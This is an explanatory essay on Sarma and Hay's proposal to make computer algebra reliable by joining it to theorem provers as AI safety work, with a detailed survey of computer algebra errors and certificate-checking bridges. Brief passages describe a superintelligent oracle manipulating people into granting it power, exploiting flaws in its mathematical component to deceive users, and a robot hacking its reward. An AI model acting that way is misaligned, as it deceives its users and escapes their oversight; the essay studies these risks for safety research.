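# Sarma and Hay on reliable mathematical software as a testbed for Oracle AI

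## What do Sarma and Hay argue?

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay argue that making computer algebra systems more reliable, and joining them to theorem provers, would give AI safety researchers concrete problems to work on. Computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica and Maple, calculate with formulas to simplify expressions, solve equations or find integrals. Theorem provers, such as Isabelle and Lean, check proofs step by step against fixed logical rules. Sarma and Hay connect this software to safety through "Oracle AI", the idea of a highly capable AI system that only answers questions.

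Sarma and Hay released a preprint of their paper on 9 August 2017, and the journal *Informatica* published the final version that December (volume 41, number 4, pages 451–461). Sarma was then at the Emory University School of Medicine in Atlanta, and Hay was at Vicarious FPC, an AI company in San Francisco. The paper appeared in a special issue on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every field. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, Carey, Maas and colleagues (2017) sorted the seven contributions into four that map the strategic situation and three that argue for particular kinds of research. Sarma and Hay wrote two of those three. One recommends studying the values that humans share with other mammals, as a starting point for teaching human values to machines. The other is on computer algebra, and the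 editors introduced it as "another concrete avenue for AI safety research".

### The hope for an oracle, and the worry

Much AI safety research starts from the fear that a powerful system with slightly wrong goals could do enormous damage. Researchers call the task of getting the goals right the value alignment problem. An Oracle AI could affect the world only through what its user did with its answers. Some researchers hoped that this would remove the immediate need to solve value alignment, and that the oracle could then help them design safe AI systems that act on their own. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, describes the idea as a regularly proposed solution and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name.

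In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. The danger, in a passage that Sarma and Hay quote at length, is that a superintelligent oracle could manipulate people. It could guess each person's weaknesses, offer a world without poverty or disease, and find the argument that would convince that person to grant it power or freedom. Even well-meaning people would be vulnerable, because the oracle could appeal to their good intentions. Sarma and Hay list several kinds of restriction that researchers have proposed in response: confining the system physically, keeping it away from any machinery it could move, limiting its answers to yes or no, running it inside a simulated world, and resetting it after each question so that it cannot persuade someone gradually over many answers.

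Sarma and Hay also use "oracle" in a narrower sense. A *domain-specific oracle* is a component that a person or a larger AI system queries for one kind of task. They regard computer algebra systems as primitive domain-specific oracles for mathematics, and can imagine similar oracles for physics, cell biology or even ethics. Such a component poses little risk while people use it only for its own kind of task, but they argue that its flaws could matter a good deal inside a more general system. A superintelligent oracle might exploit a weakness in its mathematical component to give users answers that are hard to verify, and so carry out a plan without their noticing.

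### Calculating an answer and proving a statement

A computer algebra system does roughly what an applied mathematician or theoretical physicist would do with pencil and paper. One of the earliest, Martinus Veltman's Schoonschip, handled calculations in quantum field theory that led to the unified account of the electromagnetic and weak forces. Current systems also cover matrices, limits and much else, usually in an interactive session where the user types in questions. The single interface connects to a large collection of separate algorithms, and the systems sometimes give wrong answers because not every expression has one precise meaning.

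In a theorem prover, the user states a claim and builds a proof of it, often with automated help. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A system is sound if it never accepts a false statement as proved. According to the textbook for Lean, a prover that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, automated tools are designed for power and efficiency, often sacrificing guaranteed soundness.

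For example, a computer algebra system given 1 + 2 + … + *n* returns the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and the user trusts the result. In a theorem prover, the user would state that the formula holds for every *n* and prove it by induction. For *n* = 1, both sides equal 1. If the formula holds for some *n*, adding the next number gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1), which equals (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, the same formula with *n* + 1 in place of *n*. The formula therefore holds for every whole number from 1 upwards. The prover checks each step, including the algebra.

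Such checking is only as reliable as the program that does it. Lean and similar provers therefore leave the final check to a *kernel*, a small program that implements the logic and little else. The user can find a proof with any search tool, however complicated or buggy, because the kernel checks the finished proof. According to the online guide *What is the kernel?*, Lean's kernel is small enough that outside programmers can write their own versions and use them to recheck Lean's proofs.

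The drawback of theorem provers is the labour they require. In *Certified Computer Algebra on Top of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, Kaliszyk and Wiedijk (2007) point out that even adding fractions or differentiating a polynomial takes significant experience with a theorem prover. They also note that all the major computer algebra systems make errors. Engineers have mostly reserved theorem provers for hardware and critical software, where a mistake can be very expensive.

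Sarma and Hay call the separation between computer algebra systems and theorem provers a historical anomaly. The logicians whose early twentieth-century work made it possible to mechanise mathematics might have seen little difference in principle between computing a particular polynomial and proving a theorem by induction. The wish to combine the two kinds of software was not new in 2017. Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, had proposed using computer algebra to search for a solution and a theorem prover to check it.

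### The argument

Sarma and Hay spread their reasoning over several sections and do not number it. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. People who build highly capable AI will use specialised mathematical components in it.
2. Computer algebra will stay useful, and fairly stable in its design, for several decades.
3. Computer algebra systems have known design flaws, which could cause accidents or which a larger AI system could exploit.
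4. Theorem provers offer a standard of soundness that computer algebra lacks.
5. Joining computer algebra to theorem provers is therefore useful safety work, and researchers can begin it now.

Sarma and Hay state as an assumption that future AI will rely on mathematical components. They say more about whether computer algebra will last. By 2017 researchers had begun to use machine learning to choose among algorithms in computer algebra and to help with proofs. Sarma and Hay take this as a sign that machine learning will strengthen both fields and is unlikely to absorb them. This forecast matters because if AI developers stopped using anything like Mathematica or Maple, fixing the flaws in those programs would do little for the safety of later AI.

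The claim about harm covers both accidents and deliberate exploitation, and accidents are much easier to picture. If an engineering design depends on a long series of calculations and an early one is wrong, the error spreads through everything that follows and may be costly and hard to trace. Exploitation requires a system that can deceive its users and has some reason to. Sarma and Hay give no worked example of how such a system would exploit a flaw in computer algebra, and they concede that their arguments about superintelligent oracles are "highly schematic". They call systems without the flaws that researchers have already identified *robust computer algebra*. Such systems would leave a larger AI fewer weaknesses to exploit, which in their view might reduce the need for stronger restrictions on the AI as a whole.

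Sarma and Hay argue for starting early because delay could be dangerous. The key breakthroughs in AI might come before anyone knows how to control the result. Few academic fields work towards goals as distant and uncertain as those of AI safety, so Sarma and Hay suggest looking for existing research that serves the long-term aim. Computer algebra and theorem proving suit this approach because specialists in those fields had spent decades trying to connect their systems for their own reasons.

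The proposal could also be useful even if nobody builds an oracle. Researchers might use the combined software to prove that other parts of an AI system behave as specified. Some theorists of safe AI, such as those who study how an ideal agent should make decisions, may want formal guarantees for their results. If a derivation used computer algebra at any step, the systems of 2017 could not have provided that guarantee. This argument needs far fewer assumptions about superintelligence than the rest of their case, though Sarma and Hay give it only a few sentences.

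### Why mathematics and not Watson

Computer algebra is an odd place to look for a forerunner of Oracle AI, because by 2017 other programs already answered questions in ordinary English. The best known was IBM's Watson, which had beaten the most accomplished human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Search engines had begun to show panels of facts above their results, and Wolfram Alpha answered queries from a large, curated database.

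Sarma and Hay passed over all of these programs, mainly because their underlying technology varied so much. IBM built the original Watson before deep learning transformed language processing, then rebuilt later versions around the newer methods. Wolfram Alpha did not depend on learning from large amounts of text. A safety analysis of one product might therefore not apply to its rivals, or even to its own next version. Sarma and Hay also suspected that these programs were designed to answer questions because consumers found that convenient, which is no reason to expect the same design in a superintelligent system. Wolfram Alpha's reliance on structured data also suggested to them that developers could replace much of the language processing.

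Variety alone cannot settle the matter, though, because it also counts against computer algebra systems, which Sarma and Hay describe as large collections of algorithms that only look like a single coherent program. Mathematics does have a clear standard for a right answer, and theorem provers can enforce it. There was no comparable way to certify an answer about films or historical figures.

In a footnote, Sarma and Hay doubt whether the language-based question answerers of 2017 would keep a stable enough design to serve as standalone components of AI systems many years later. But they do not reject Oracle AI as a safety strategy, and they expect significant breakthroughs in it. They also accept that bias, overgeneralisation and privacy in language software deserved attention at the time.

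### How bold a proposal?

Sarma and Hay compare their aim with that of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues on accidents in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues illustrate five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase because going around it would be slower (side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It should also behave well when people can check its work only occasionally, experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and cope with a factory floor after training in an office. Amodei and colleagues deliberately leave out superintelligence. They think researchers can discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tend to lead to imprecise speculation.

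Sarma and Hay also dislike imprecise speculation, but they want to be "a bit more bold" and address superintelligence directly. Amodei and colleagues remark that systems that only give people recommendations typically have limited potential for harm compared with systems that control machinery. Sarma and Hay instead build on Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's concern that the answers themselves become hazardous once the system giving them is superintelligent.

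The projects they propose are modest by comparison. One is to catalogue the most widely used computer algebra algorithms, perhaps by analysing source code on GitHub, so that researchers know which to make reliable first. They also want an estimate of the labour needed to rebuild a minimal computer algebra system on top of a theorem prover. Another project would link theorem provers to SMT solvers, programs that automatically test whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. A more ambitious project is a proof checker for combined systems. Checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding it, so a good checker might, in some areas of mathematics, spare researchers from repairing the computer algebra system itself.

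Sarma and Hay also propose that researchers predict what existing algorithms could do with much more powerful hardware, for example on physics problems that are currently out of reach. This would give their own forecast about the lasting value of computer algebra a firmer basis. The last project is a cognitive science study of whether computer algebra has merely made mathematicians and physicists faster or has let them solve problems they otherwise could not have solved. They think an undergraduate thesis could combine the catalogue of algorithms, an estimate of what certified versions would require, and the study of mathematical practice. A doctoral student might develop the combined architecture that proof checking needs. They suggest starting by connecting the Wolfram Language, the language of Mathematica, to Coq, Lean or one of the HOL family of provers.

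Sarma and Hay analyze only systems that perform mathematical computation, and they make no claim about oracles in general. They do not think existing research can cover everything AI safety needs, because superintelligence raises problems that have no counterpart today. They want to be bolder than Amodei and colleagues, but they say they are not offering a "bold and profound new agenda" and describe the projects as achievable goals that may lead to more substantial work.

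## How do computer algebra systems go wrong, and how far should their answers be doubted?

Sarma and Hay trace the design flaws of computer algebra systems to their patchwork of algorithms, in which an expression can change meaning as it passes from one algorithm to the next. They accept that this never causes trouble for most users.

### Two small examples and a harder one

In one of Sarma and Hay's examples, the system solves an equation with a fraction of polynomials on one side and answers *x* = 1, although the fraction has no value there. The equation (*x* − 1)²/(*x* − 1) = 0 illustrates the problem. It has no solution, because at *x* = 1 the left side becomes 0/0. But the simplifier runs before the solver and cancels a factor, leaving *x* − 1 = 0, and the solver correctly reports that *x* = 1 solves this new equation. Cancelling is legitimate when the fraction is only an arrangement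 of symbols, but not when the question is about numbers, and no part of the program recorded that *x* = 1 was excluded.

Their other example is the integral of *x*ⁿ. The system returns *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1), which is right for every *n* except −1, where the true answer is ln *x*. A user who sets *n* = −1 before integrating gets the logarithm, but one who sets it afterwards gets a division by zero. Researchers call it the *specialization problem* when inserting a value into a general formula gives a different result from inserting it before the computation.

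A different constant of integration would have repaired the formula. The constant may depend on *n*, so the system could have subtracted 1/(*n* + 1) and returned (*x*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(*n* + 1). If *h* = *n* + 1, this fraction is (*x*ʰ − 1)/*h*. It approaches ln *x* as *h* shrinks to zero, because *x*ʰ equals 1 + *h* ln *x* plus terms in *h*² and higher powers. For *x* = 2 and *n* = −0.99 it is about 0.696, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Substituting *n* = −1 would still produce 0/0, but the limit would be the right answer, whereas the usual formula has no limit there.

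A student might catch both of these mistakes, but an older one is harder to see. In 2007 Kaliszyk and Wiedijk asked Maple to integrate exp(−(*x* − 1)²)/√*x* from zero to infinity. Direct numerical integration gave 1.9737. They then replaced the 1 with *t*, had Maple find a general formula, and substituted *t* = 1, which gave 0.4119 instead.

A rough check rules out 0.4119. Between 0 and 1 the exponential never drops below about 0.368, and the area under 1/√*x* over that interval is exactly 2, so that part of the integral alone exceeds 0.7. The correct value is 1.9737. Maple's formula contains *t* only as *t*², so it gives the same value for *t* = 1 and *t* = −1, and 0.4119 is the correct value for *t* = −1. Maple had returned a formula that holds for negative *t*, with no note of that condition.

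### Where the errors come from

Kaliszyk and Wiedijk list lost assumptions of this kind among the causes. The simplest case is √(*x*²), which equals *x* only if *x* is not negative. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022) describes a less obvious case in Mathematica. Mathematica correctly gave the integral of e⁻ᵗ/*t* from *z* to infinity as the standard function Γ(0, *z*), with a condition on *z*. When the option for generating conditions was switched off, it returned Γ(0, *z*) + ln *z*, which is wrong.

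Functions with several possible values can also lead to errors. Every number except zero has two square roots, so a system has to choose one, and its choice can break familiar rules. Under the usual choice, √(−1) is i. When *z* = −1, √(1/*z*) is therefore i, but 1/√*z* is 1/i, which equals −i. A simplifier that treats the two expressions as equal gets the sign wrong.

The systems also follow different conventions. Greiner-Petter and colleagues note that the inverse cotangent of −1/2 is about 2.03 in Maple and −1.11 in Mathematica. Each value is correct under its system's convention, but a formula copied from one program to the other may stop being true. Functions with the same name can also require different inputs. *Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions III* (2026) points out that both systems have a function called EllipticK, but the input to Maple's version is the square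 root of the input to Mathematica's.

Undefined points, as in the solver example, also cause errors. Programmers can add a check for division by zero, but recognising that an expression equals zero is a hard problem. *Rewrite System Showdown* (2026) discusses a rule that rewrites *b*/*a* as 1/(*a*/*b*) provided that *b* is not zero. If the program only checks whether *b* is literally written as 0, then a *b* of *x* − *x* passes the check and the rule creates a division by zero.

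Some errors are plain programming mistakes. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, got completely wrong results from Mathematica. Their work involved only polynomials and whole numbers, some with about ten thousand digits, so rounding could not have caused the errors. Mathematica was computing determinants of large integer matrices incorrectly, and Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016), in *Beyond the black box*, quote the trio's complaint that nothing had changed eight months after their report. Demeyer and colleagues develop an open-source rival, SageMath, and concede that open code has bugs too. SymPy, an open-source computer algebra library for Python, had one in its computation of residues, a quantity from complex analysis. According to its guide for contributors, *Writing Tests*, SymPy found the right residue for a function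 with (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) + 1 in the denominator, but returned 0 when the denominator was multiplied out as *x*² − 3*x* + 3.

### How often does it happen?

Good figures on wrong answers are scarce, because most large tests measure how many problems a system can solve. Desmond (2026), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, generated functions systematically and differentiated them to get 49,538 distinct integrals with known answers. In a first run, SymPy solved 95.1% of them and Mathematica 95.9%. *Computer Algebra Independent Differential Equations Tests* (2025) reports that Maple solved 96.1% of 25,416 differential equation problems, Mathematica 94.9% and SymPy 70.6%.

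Most of the remainder are not dangerous errors. When SymPy failed on one of Desmond's integrals, it returned the integral unevaluated, so the user could see that it had failed. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024), which tested SymPy on 10,000 integrals, also found that SymPy failed to find a solution more often than it made a mistake.

Wrong answers can't be counted unless someone checks for them, and often no one does. Abbasi (2025), in *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests*, describes a 2023 run of 85,963 integrals through eight systems, only three of which had their answers verified. Smaller tests can be stricter. *Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions in Mixed Towers* (2026) uses fifty difficult integrals and checks answers by differentiating them. The open-source system FriCAS solved 49 and correctly left the other unevaluated, since it has no elementary answer, while FriCAS's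 older relative AXIOM solved 35.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues looked for wrong answers by testing Mathematica and Maple against the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's online library of formulas, which specialists have proofread over many years. If a formula is correct, both systems should agree with it. The researchers turned the library's 9,977 formulas into 6,623 test cases and translated 4,713 of these for Mathematica, which confirmed 1,235 by algebra. For most of the others, they inserted numbers and compared the two sides. Another 784 passed, and 1,784 failed.

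The 38% failure rate is a poor measure of Mathematica's reliability, because most of the failures came from translations that had missed a condition stated elsewhere in the library or from differing conventions for many-valued functions. The researchers attributed to Mathematica errors in six formulas involving conditional results, plus one formula that crashed the program. They probably missed some errors, because tracing failures by hand is slow and they deliberately chose test values away from the places where many-valued functions jump, where one would expect errors.

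In June 2026 Ernest Ryu, a professor of applied mathematics at UCLA, told SymPy's mailing list that he and his students had audited parts of its code with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In that message, *AI-assisted SymPy audit*, Ryu (2026) reported "many relatively simple correctness issues". He said a person had confirmed each one, but he didn't say how many there were. One SymPy developer replied that the project already had 4,690 open issues, a count that includes many issues other than wrong answers.

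Raw counts of bug reports are unreliable. In *Intent and transparency about my research on automated regression testing*, Fu (2026) resubmitted two reports of machine-found problems to SymPy, saying that two developers had verified them. A SymPy maintainer found that one problem had already been fixed and that the other was not really a bug.

None of these studies gives an error rate that a user could apply to the next calculation. They suggest that wrong answers are much rarer than failures to answer, but that anyone who looks hard will find some. A sensible precaution is to try a new tool first on a problem with a known answer. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) adopts this as a rule, and the check exposed a routine in a computer algebra library that failed on the examples in its own documentation.

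### Grading the answers

Sarma and Hay suggest attaching a rough degree of confidence to each result. Experts could compile lists of known weaknesses, so that users would know, for example, to double-check a certain kind of integral. Durán and colleagues had similarly argued that vendors should tell users about known bugs. In a collection of computer-checked proofs, a flag could mark each step that relied on computer algebra. Sarma and Hay mention a proof that *n*⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number *n* from 5 upwards, in which Maple expanded (*x* + 1)⁵ and the theorem prover Isabelle handled the induction. They ask how much the use of Maple should lower confidence in the result, but give no figure. Maple is surely less likely to make a mistake when expanding a polynomial than when evaluating an integral that contains an unknown *t*.

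Sarma and Hay's scheme is far cruder than logical induction, an algorithm published in 2016 that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language. They compare their scheme to the routine tests that programmers write, which don't prove that a program is correct in general but catch many mistakes.

They also propose chaining the estimates together when a calculation has many steps. For example, if a result needs twenty steps, each step is 99% reliable, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Independence is a strong assumption, since the same routine may run at several steps and fail at all of them together. Without it, the chance could lie anywhere between 80% and 99%. Grading a long calculation would therefore require knowing which failures occur together, as well as how reliable each algorithm is.

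Sarma and Hay add that a result may deserve less trust if the computer algebra came early in the calculation. In the chain just described, its position makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in any order and a mistake at step 20 ruins the final answer as surely as one at step 1. Their advice makes sense if people also use the intermediate results, because a mistake at step 1 can spoil all twenty of them. But an early error also has more chances to produce something visibly absurd, which is a reason for slightly more trust if nothing absurd turns up. The combinatorics researchers found a sign error of their own, which had corrupted two days of output, when they noticed that a discrepancy was exactly twice a quantity they already knew.

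### When two systems agree

Their last suggestion is to trust a result more if two systems confirm it, especially systems built by different people on different principles. *Linear Algebra with Disordered Sparse Matrices that have Spatial Structure* describes a case from particle physics. Hayakawa and Kinoshita published an incorrect result because of how they handled a mathematical object called the ε-tensor in a program called FORM. They also checked the result in FORM, so the check could repeat the mistake. The error was found because another group used a different program, REDUCE.

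Checking an answer with a second system helps more the more independent the two systems are. Suppose each system errs on 1% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one question in 10,000. If half of each system's errors come from a shared routine, both will give the same wrong answer on one question in 200.

Such sharing is common. Desmond notes that most general-purpose systems, including Mathematica and Maple, first try some version of the same method on an integral, guessing the general form of the answer and solving for the missing coefficients. His results give a rough test of whether the systems fail independently. In the first run, SymPy left 2,431 integrals unsolved and Mathematica left 2,049. If the failures were unrelated, about 100 integrals would appear on both lists, but 503 did. Shared algorithms may not explain the whole excess, because some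 integrals are harder by any method, and these were failures to answer, not wrong answers. Even so, it would be rash to multiply the two systems' error rates to estimate how often both are wrong. A system built differently helps more. After longer attempts, neither SymPy nor Mathematica could solve 232 of the 503, but FriCAS, which uses a fuller version of the standard integration algorithm, solved 218 of them.

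Disagreement between answers can also mislead. Two correct integrals of the same function may differ by a constant, as *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1) and (*x*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(*n* + 1) do, so a naive comparison would report an error where there is none.

### When someone is looking for the errors

Everything so far assumes that people ask questions for ordinary reasons. In that kind of use, a computer algebra system can seem almost flawless. The large Maple project behind *Uniformization of embedded surfaces* (2016) met only one significant bug, in the numerical values of a single special function. Ryu and his students, who were deliberately looking for bugs, found many in SymPy. The programs and years differ, but one would expect a deliberate search to find more bugs than ordinary use does.

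An average error rate reflects the questions people happen to ask, so it can mislead when somebody chooses questions to get a wrong answer. If a system errs on one question in a million, that person needs to find the question only once and can then reuse it. Sometimes rewording a question is enough to cause an error, as when SymPy gave the wrong residue after somebody had multiplied out the denominator. A larger AI system that chooses what to ask its mathematical component could exploit errors in the same way, which is the case that worries Sarma and Hay. Their list of known weaknesses would help honest users decide what to double-check, but it would also help dishonest users find questions that produce wrong answers.

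## How can a theorem prover use computer algebra without trusting it?

A theorem prover can safely use an answer from a computer algebra system if it checks the answer first. How easily it can do so depends on how developers connect the two programs. Sarma and Hay adopt Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's classification of four ways to connect them.

A theorem prover can run inside the computer algebra system, as Analytica does in Mathematica to prove theorems in elementary analysis. *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems* (Harrison, 1994) points out that Analytica relies on Mathematica's unsound simplifier, so its proofs deserve no more trust than Mathematica does. Developers can also define a common language for exchanging formulas, such as OpenMath. This helps ensure that a formula has the same meaning in both programs, but it doesn't show that an answer is right. *A bi-directional extensible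 interface between Lean and Mathematica* (Lewis and Wu, 2021) mentions a project that connected HOL Light to Mathematica through OpenMath and still accepted Mathematica's results as axioms.

A bridge connects one prover to one algebra system, such as Isabelle to Maple, and its reliability depends on what the prover does with the algebra system's answers. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk instead built the computer algebra system inside the prover, so its answers are as trustworthy as the prover's theorems.

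Harrison listed three policies a theorem prover can adopt for an answer from a computer algebra system. The prover can trust the answer completely. It can trust the answer partially and tag the resulting theorem to show that it depends on the algebra system. Or it can check the answer instead of trusting it.

### An expansion taken on trust

Ballarin, Homann and Calmet (1995), in *Theorems and Algorithms*, followed the first policy when they connected Isabelle to Maple. One of their examples is the proof that Sarma and Hay reproduce, of *n*⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for *n* ≥ 5. The induction starts at *n* = 5, where the two sides are equal. For the next step, Isabelle assumes that *x*⁵ ≤ 5ˣ for some *x* of at least 5, and has to show that (*x* + 1)⁵ ≤ 5ˣ⁺¹. Maple expands both sides, which leaves

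*x*⁵ + 5*x*⁴ + 10*x*³ + 10*x*² + 5*x* + 1 ≤ 5 · 5ˣ.

Ballarin and colleagues finished the proof by hand, with a separate estimate for each term. There is a quicker way that doesn't need the expansion. Since *x* is at least 5, *x* + 1 is at most (6/5)*x*, and therefore

(*x* + 1)⁵ ≤ (6/5)⁵*x*⁵ = 2.48832*x*⁵ ≤ 5*x*⁵ ≤ 5 · 5ˣ.

Sarma and Hay call the result a "polynomial identity", but it is an inequality, and 5ⁿ is not a polynomial. The only polynomial identity in the proof is Maple's expansion of (*x* + 1)⁵.

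That expansion enters Isabelle as a new axiom, so an error in it could affect far more than this proof. If Maple had left off the final 1, Isabelle would have an axiom equating (*x* + 1)⁵ with (*x* + 1)⁵ − 1, which implies that 1 = 0. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including the false claim that 4⁵ ≤ 5⁴.

Ballarin and colleagues show a Maple session in which the user enters the equation *a* = 0, divides it by *a* and gets 1 = 0. Their bridge therefore makes Isabelle prove certain conditions, such as that a divisor is not zero, before it calls Maple. This stops Isabelle from sending Maple an improper question, but it does not protect against a bug in Maple.

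Ballarin and colleagues say Isabelle could have proved all their examples by itself, though very inefficiently when the numbers were large. This contradicts Sarma and Hay's claim that neither system could have solved this problem alone. Sarma and Hay also ask how much the use of Maple should lower confidence in the result. It need not lower it at all, because Isabelle can multiply out (*x* + 1)⁵ and compare it with the original polynomial.

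### An integral that the prover checks

Harrison's slides include a better example of cooperation, from the link between HOL and Maple that he built with Laurent Théry. They wanted the integral of sin³ *u* from 0 to *t*, and Maple gave

−⅓ sin² *t* cos *t* − ⅔ cos *t* + ⅔.

HOL doesn't need to know how Maple found this formula. It only has to differentiate it, which is a mechanical task, and see whether the result is sin³ *t*. The derivative came out as

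−⅓(2 sin *t* cos² *t* − sin³ *t*) + ⅔ sin *t*,

and neither HOL nor Maple simplified this to sin³ *t*. So Harrison and Théry replaced sin *t* by *x* and cos *t* by *y*, subtracted the hoped-for *x*³, and had Maple factorize the difference:

−⅓(2*xy*² − *x*³) + ⅔*x* − *x*³ = −⅔*x*(*y*² + *x*² − 1).

HOL can confirm this equation by multiplying out the right-hand side. The last bracket is zero, because sin² *t* + cos² *t* = 1, so the derivative is sin³ *t*. Maple's formula also equals 0 when *t* = 0, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus it is the integral of sin³ from 0 to *t*.

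The proof uses Maple twice, but a mistake in either of Maple's answers would only have made the check fail. HOL also adds precision, because mathematicians have several definitions of an integral and the HOL theorem uses a specific one.

### Which answers are cheap to check?

The factorization in this example is a *certificate*, extra data that lets another program check an answer with little computation. Often the answer is its own certificate. A program can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, or a solution of an equation by substituting it into the equation. Lewis and Wu do the same with matrices. Mathematica splits a matrix into simpler ones, and Lean multiplies them to check the result. Harrison and Théry relate this difference between searching and checking to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify but may be very hard to find.

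Some claims that no solution exists also have short certificates. For example, no numbers satisfy *x* + 2*y* ≤ 3, *x* ≥ 2 and *y* ≥ 1 together, and a program can prove this by returning the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. The conditions can be written as *x* + 2*y* − 3 ≤ 0, 2 − *x* ≤ 0 and 1 − *y* ≤ 0. Multiplying these by 1, 1 and 2 and adding them cancels the variables and leaves the contradiction 1 ≤ 0. Lewis and Wu needed only 20 lines of Lean code to have Mathematica find such multipliers for Lean's existing checker.

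However, a check may prove less than the user wants. Multiplying out the factors shows that a factorization is correct, but not that the factors can't be split further. Substituting 1 and 2 into *x*² − 3*x* + 2 = 0 shows that both are solutions, but not that they are the only ones. Here the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) shows that there are no others, because a product of numbers is zero only if one of them is zero.

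Differential equations are harder. *DSLean* (Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses SageMath to find an equation's general solution. For *y*′ = 1, SageMath returns *x* + *C*, where *C* is any constant. Differentiating confirms that each of these functions is a solution. Proving in Lean that there are no others requires a theorem about differential equations, and Lean's library had few of those. SageMath returns no certificate beyond the solution, so the tool accepts completeness as an axiom and informs the user, much as in Harrison's policy of tagging. Lewis and Wu offer the same option for identities between Bessel functions, which are common in physics and can be difficult to prove formally.

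### Computer algebra inside the prover

Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's prototype looks much like Maple, in that the user types an expression and gets a simpler one back. But the program works inside HOL Light and can only change an expression by proving that the new one is equal to it. Every simplification therefore yields a theorem and needs no separate check. If the program can't simplify an expression, it returns it unchanged.

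When Kaliszyk and Wiedijk entered *x*/*x*, the prototype did not cancel it to 1, because *x* might be zero. It returned *x* multiplied by the inverse of *x*, which is another way to write *x*/*x*. When they added the assumption that *x* is greater than 1, the same input gave 1. Similarly, √(*x*²) gave the absolute value of *x* without the assumption and *x* with it.

The prototype also gives every variable a type, such as natural number or real number. In one example it integrates *x*ⁿ from 1 to 2, with *n* a natural number, and returns a formula equivalent to (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(*n* + 1). Since −1 isn't a natural number, the division by zero behind the specialization problem never arises. The result is correct for every natural number *n*, but it leaves out other values for which the formula also holds, such as *n* = −2 and *n* = ½.

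This system expresses even approximations as exact statements. When asked for e to ten decimal places, the prototype returned 2.7182818284 plus a remainder, which a theorem guarantees is smaller than one unit in the last place.

Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's prototype could not handle the integral they had used to show Maple making a mistake, because they had not yet formalized functions with several possible values. HOL Light's logic also does not protect the user from errors in reading the input or printing the output. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk expected their system to be slower than an ordinary one by only a constant factor, but they did not test this.

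The main obstacle to rebuilding computer algebra inside a prover is labour. Sarma and Hay put the effort behind existing computer algebra systems at "many hundred man-years". Matching their range of features would mean rewriting the algorithms with a proof for every result, whereas a bridge between the prover and a computer algebra system lets developers keep the existing software.

### Bridges to Lean

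Most of the recent work connects algebra systems to Lean. *An Extensible Ad Hoc Interface between Lean and Mathematica* (Lewis, 2017) presents the bridge that Sarma and Hay cite as the latest example. Suppose a user wants to prove that *x*² − 2*x* + 1 is never negative. The bridge translates the polynomial into Mathematica's notation, Mathematica factorizes it, and the bridge translates (*x* − 1)² back. Lean then confirms that the two expressions are equal and uses the fact that squares are never negative. Mistakes in the translation or in Mathematica are harmless because Lean checks whatever comes back against the original polynomial.

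Lewis and Wu later extended the bridge to work in both directions, so a Mathematica user can send a statement to Lean and receive a proof. Murzin's *LeanLink* connects the two more closely by running Lean directly within the Wolfram Language. It can convert the Wolfram Language's proof objects into a form that Lean can check. An integral without such a proof would still need a separate check.

Rowney and colleagues designed DSLean to make writing these translations less tedious. A developer lists pairs of matching expressions, and the software translates in both directions. Besides the tool for differential equations, they used DSLean to connect Lean to Gappa, a program that calculates bounds on real numbers. Gappa can show, for instance, that *y*(1 − *y*) lies between 0 and 0.5 whenever *y* lies between 0 and 1. Gappa already produced proofs for another theorem prover, Rocq (formerly Coq),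 and DSLean turns them into Lean proofs that other people can reuse without installing Gappa.

### A certificate from Macaulay2

Macaulay2 is a computer algebra system for research in algebraic geometry. Ballard, Leykin and colleagues, in *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean*, presented a bridge to it in 2026. Their simplest example is to prove that (*x* + *y*)⁴ = 0, given that *x* and *y* are rational numbers with 2*x* = 0 and 3*y* = 0. A person would see at once that both are zero. Macaulay2 uses a general method instead, and looks for a way to write the target as a combination of the expressions that are known to be zero. It finds

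(*x* + *y*)⁴ = (½*x*³ + 2*x*²*y* + 3*xy*² + 2*y*³)(2*x*) + (⅓*y*³)(3*y*).

The first product on the right is *x*⁴ + 4*x*³*y* + 6*x*²*y*² + 4*xy*³, and the second is *y*⁴. Their sum is the expansion of (*x* + *y*)⁴, so the equation is correct. Each product contains a factor that equals zero, so (*x* + *y*)⁴ is zero too. The two multipliers, ½*x*³ + 2*x*²*y* + 3*xy*² + 2*y*³ and ⅓*y*³, are the certificate. Macaulay2 may do complicated calculations to find them, but Lean only has to multiply and compare.

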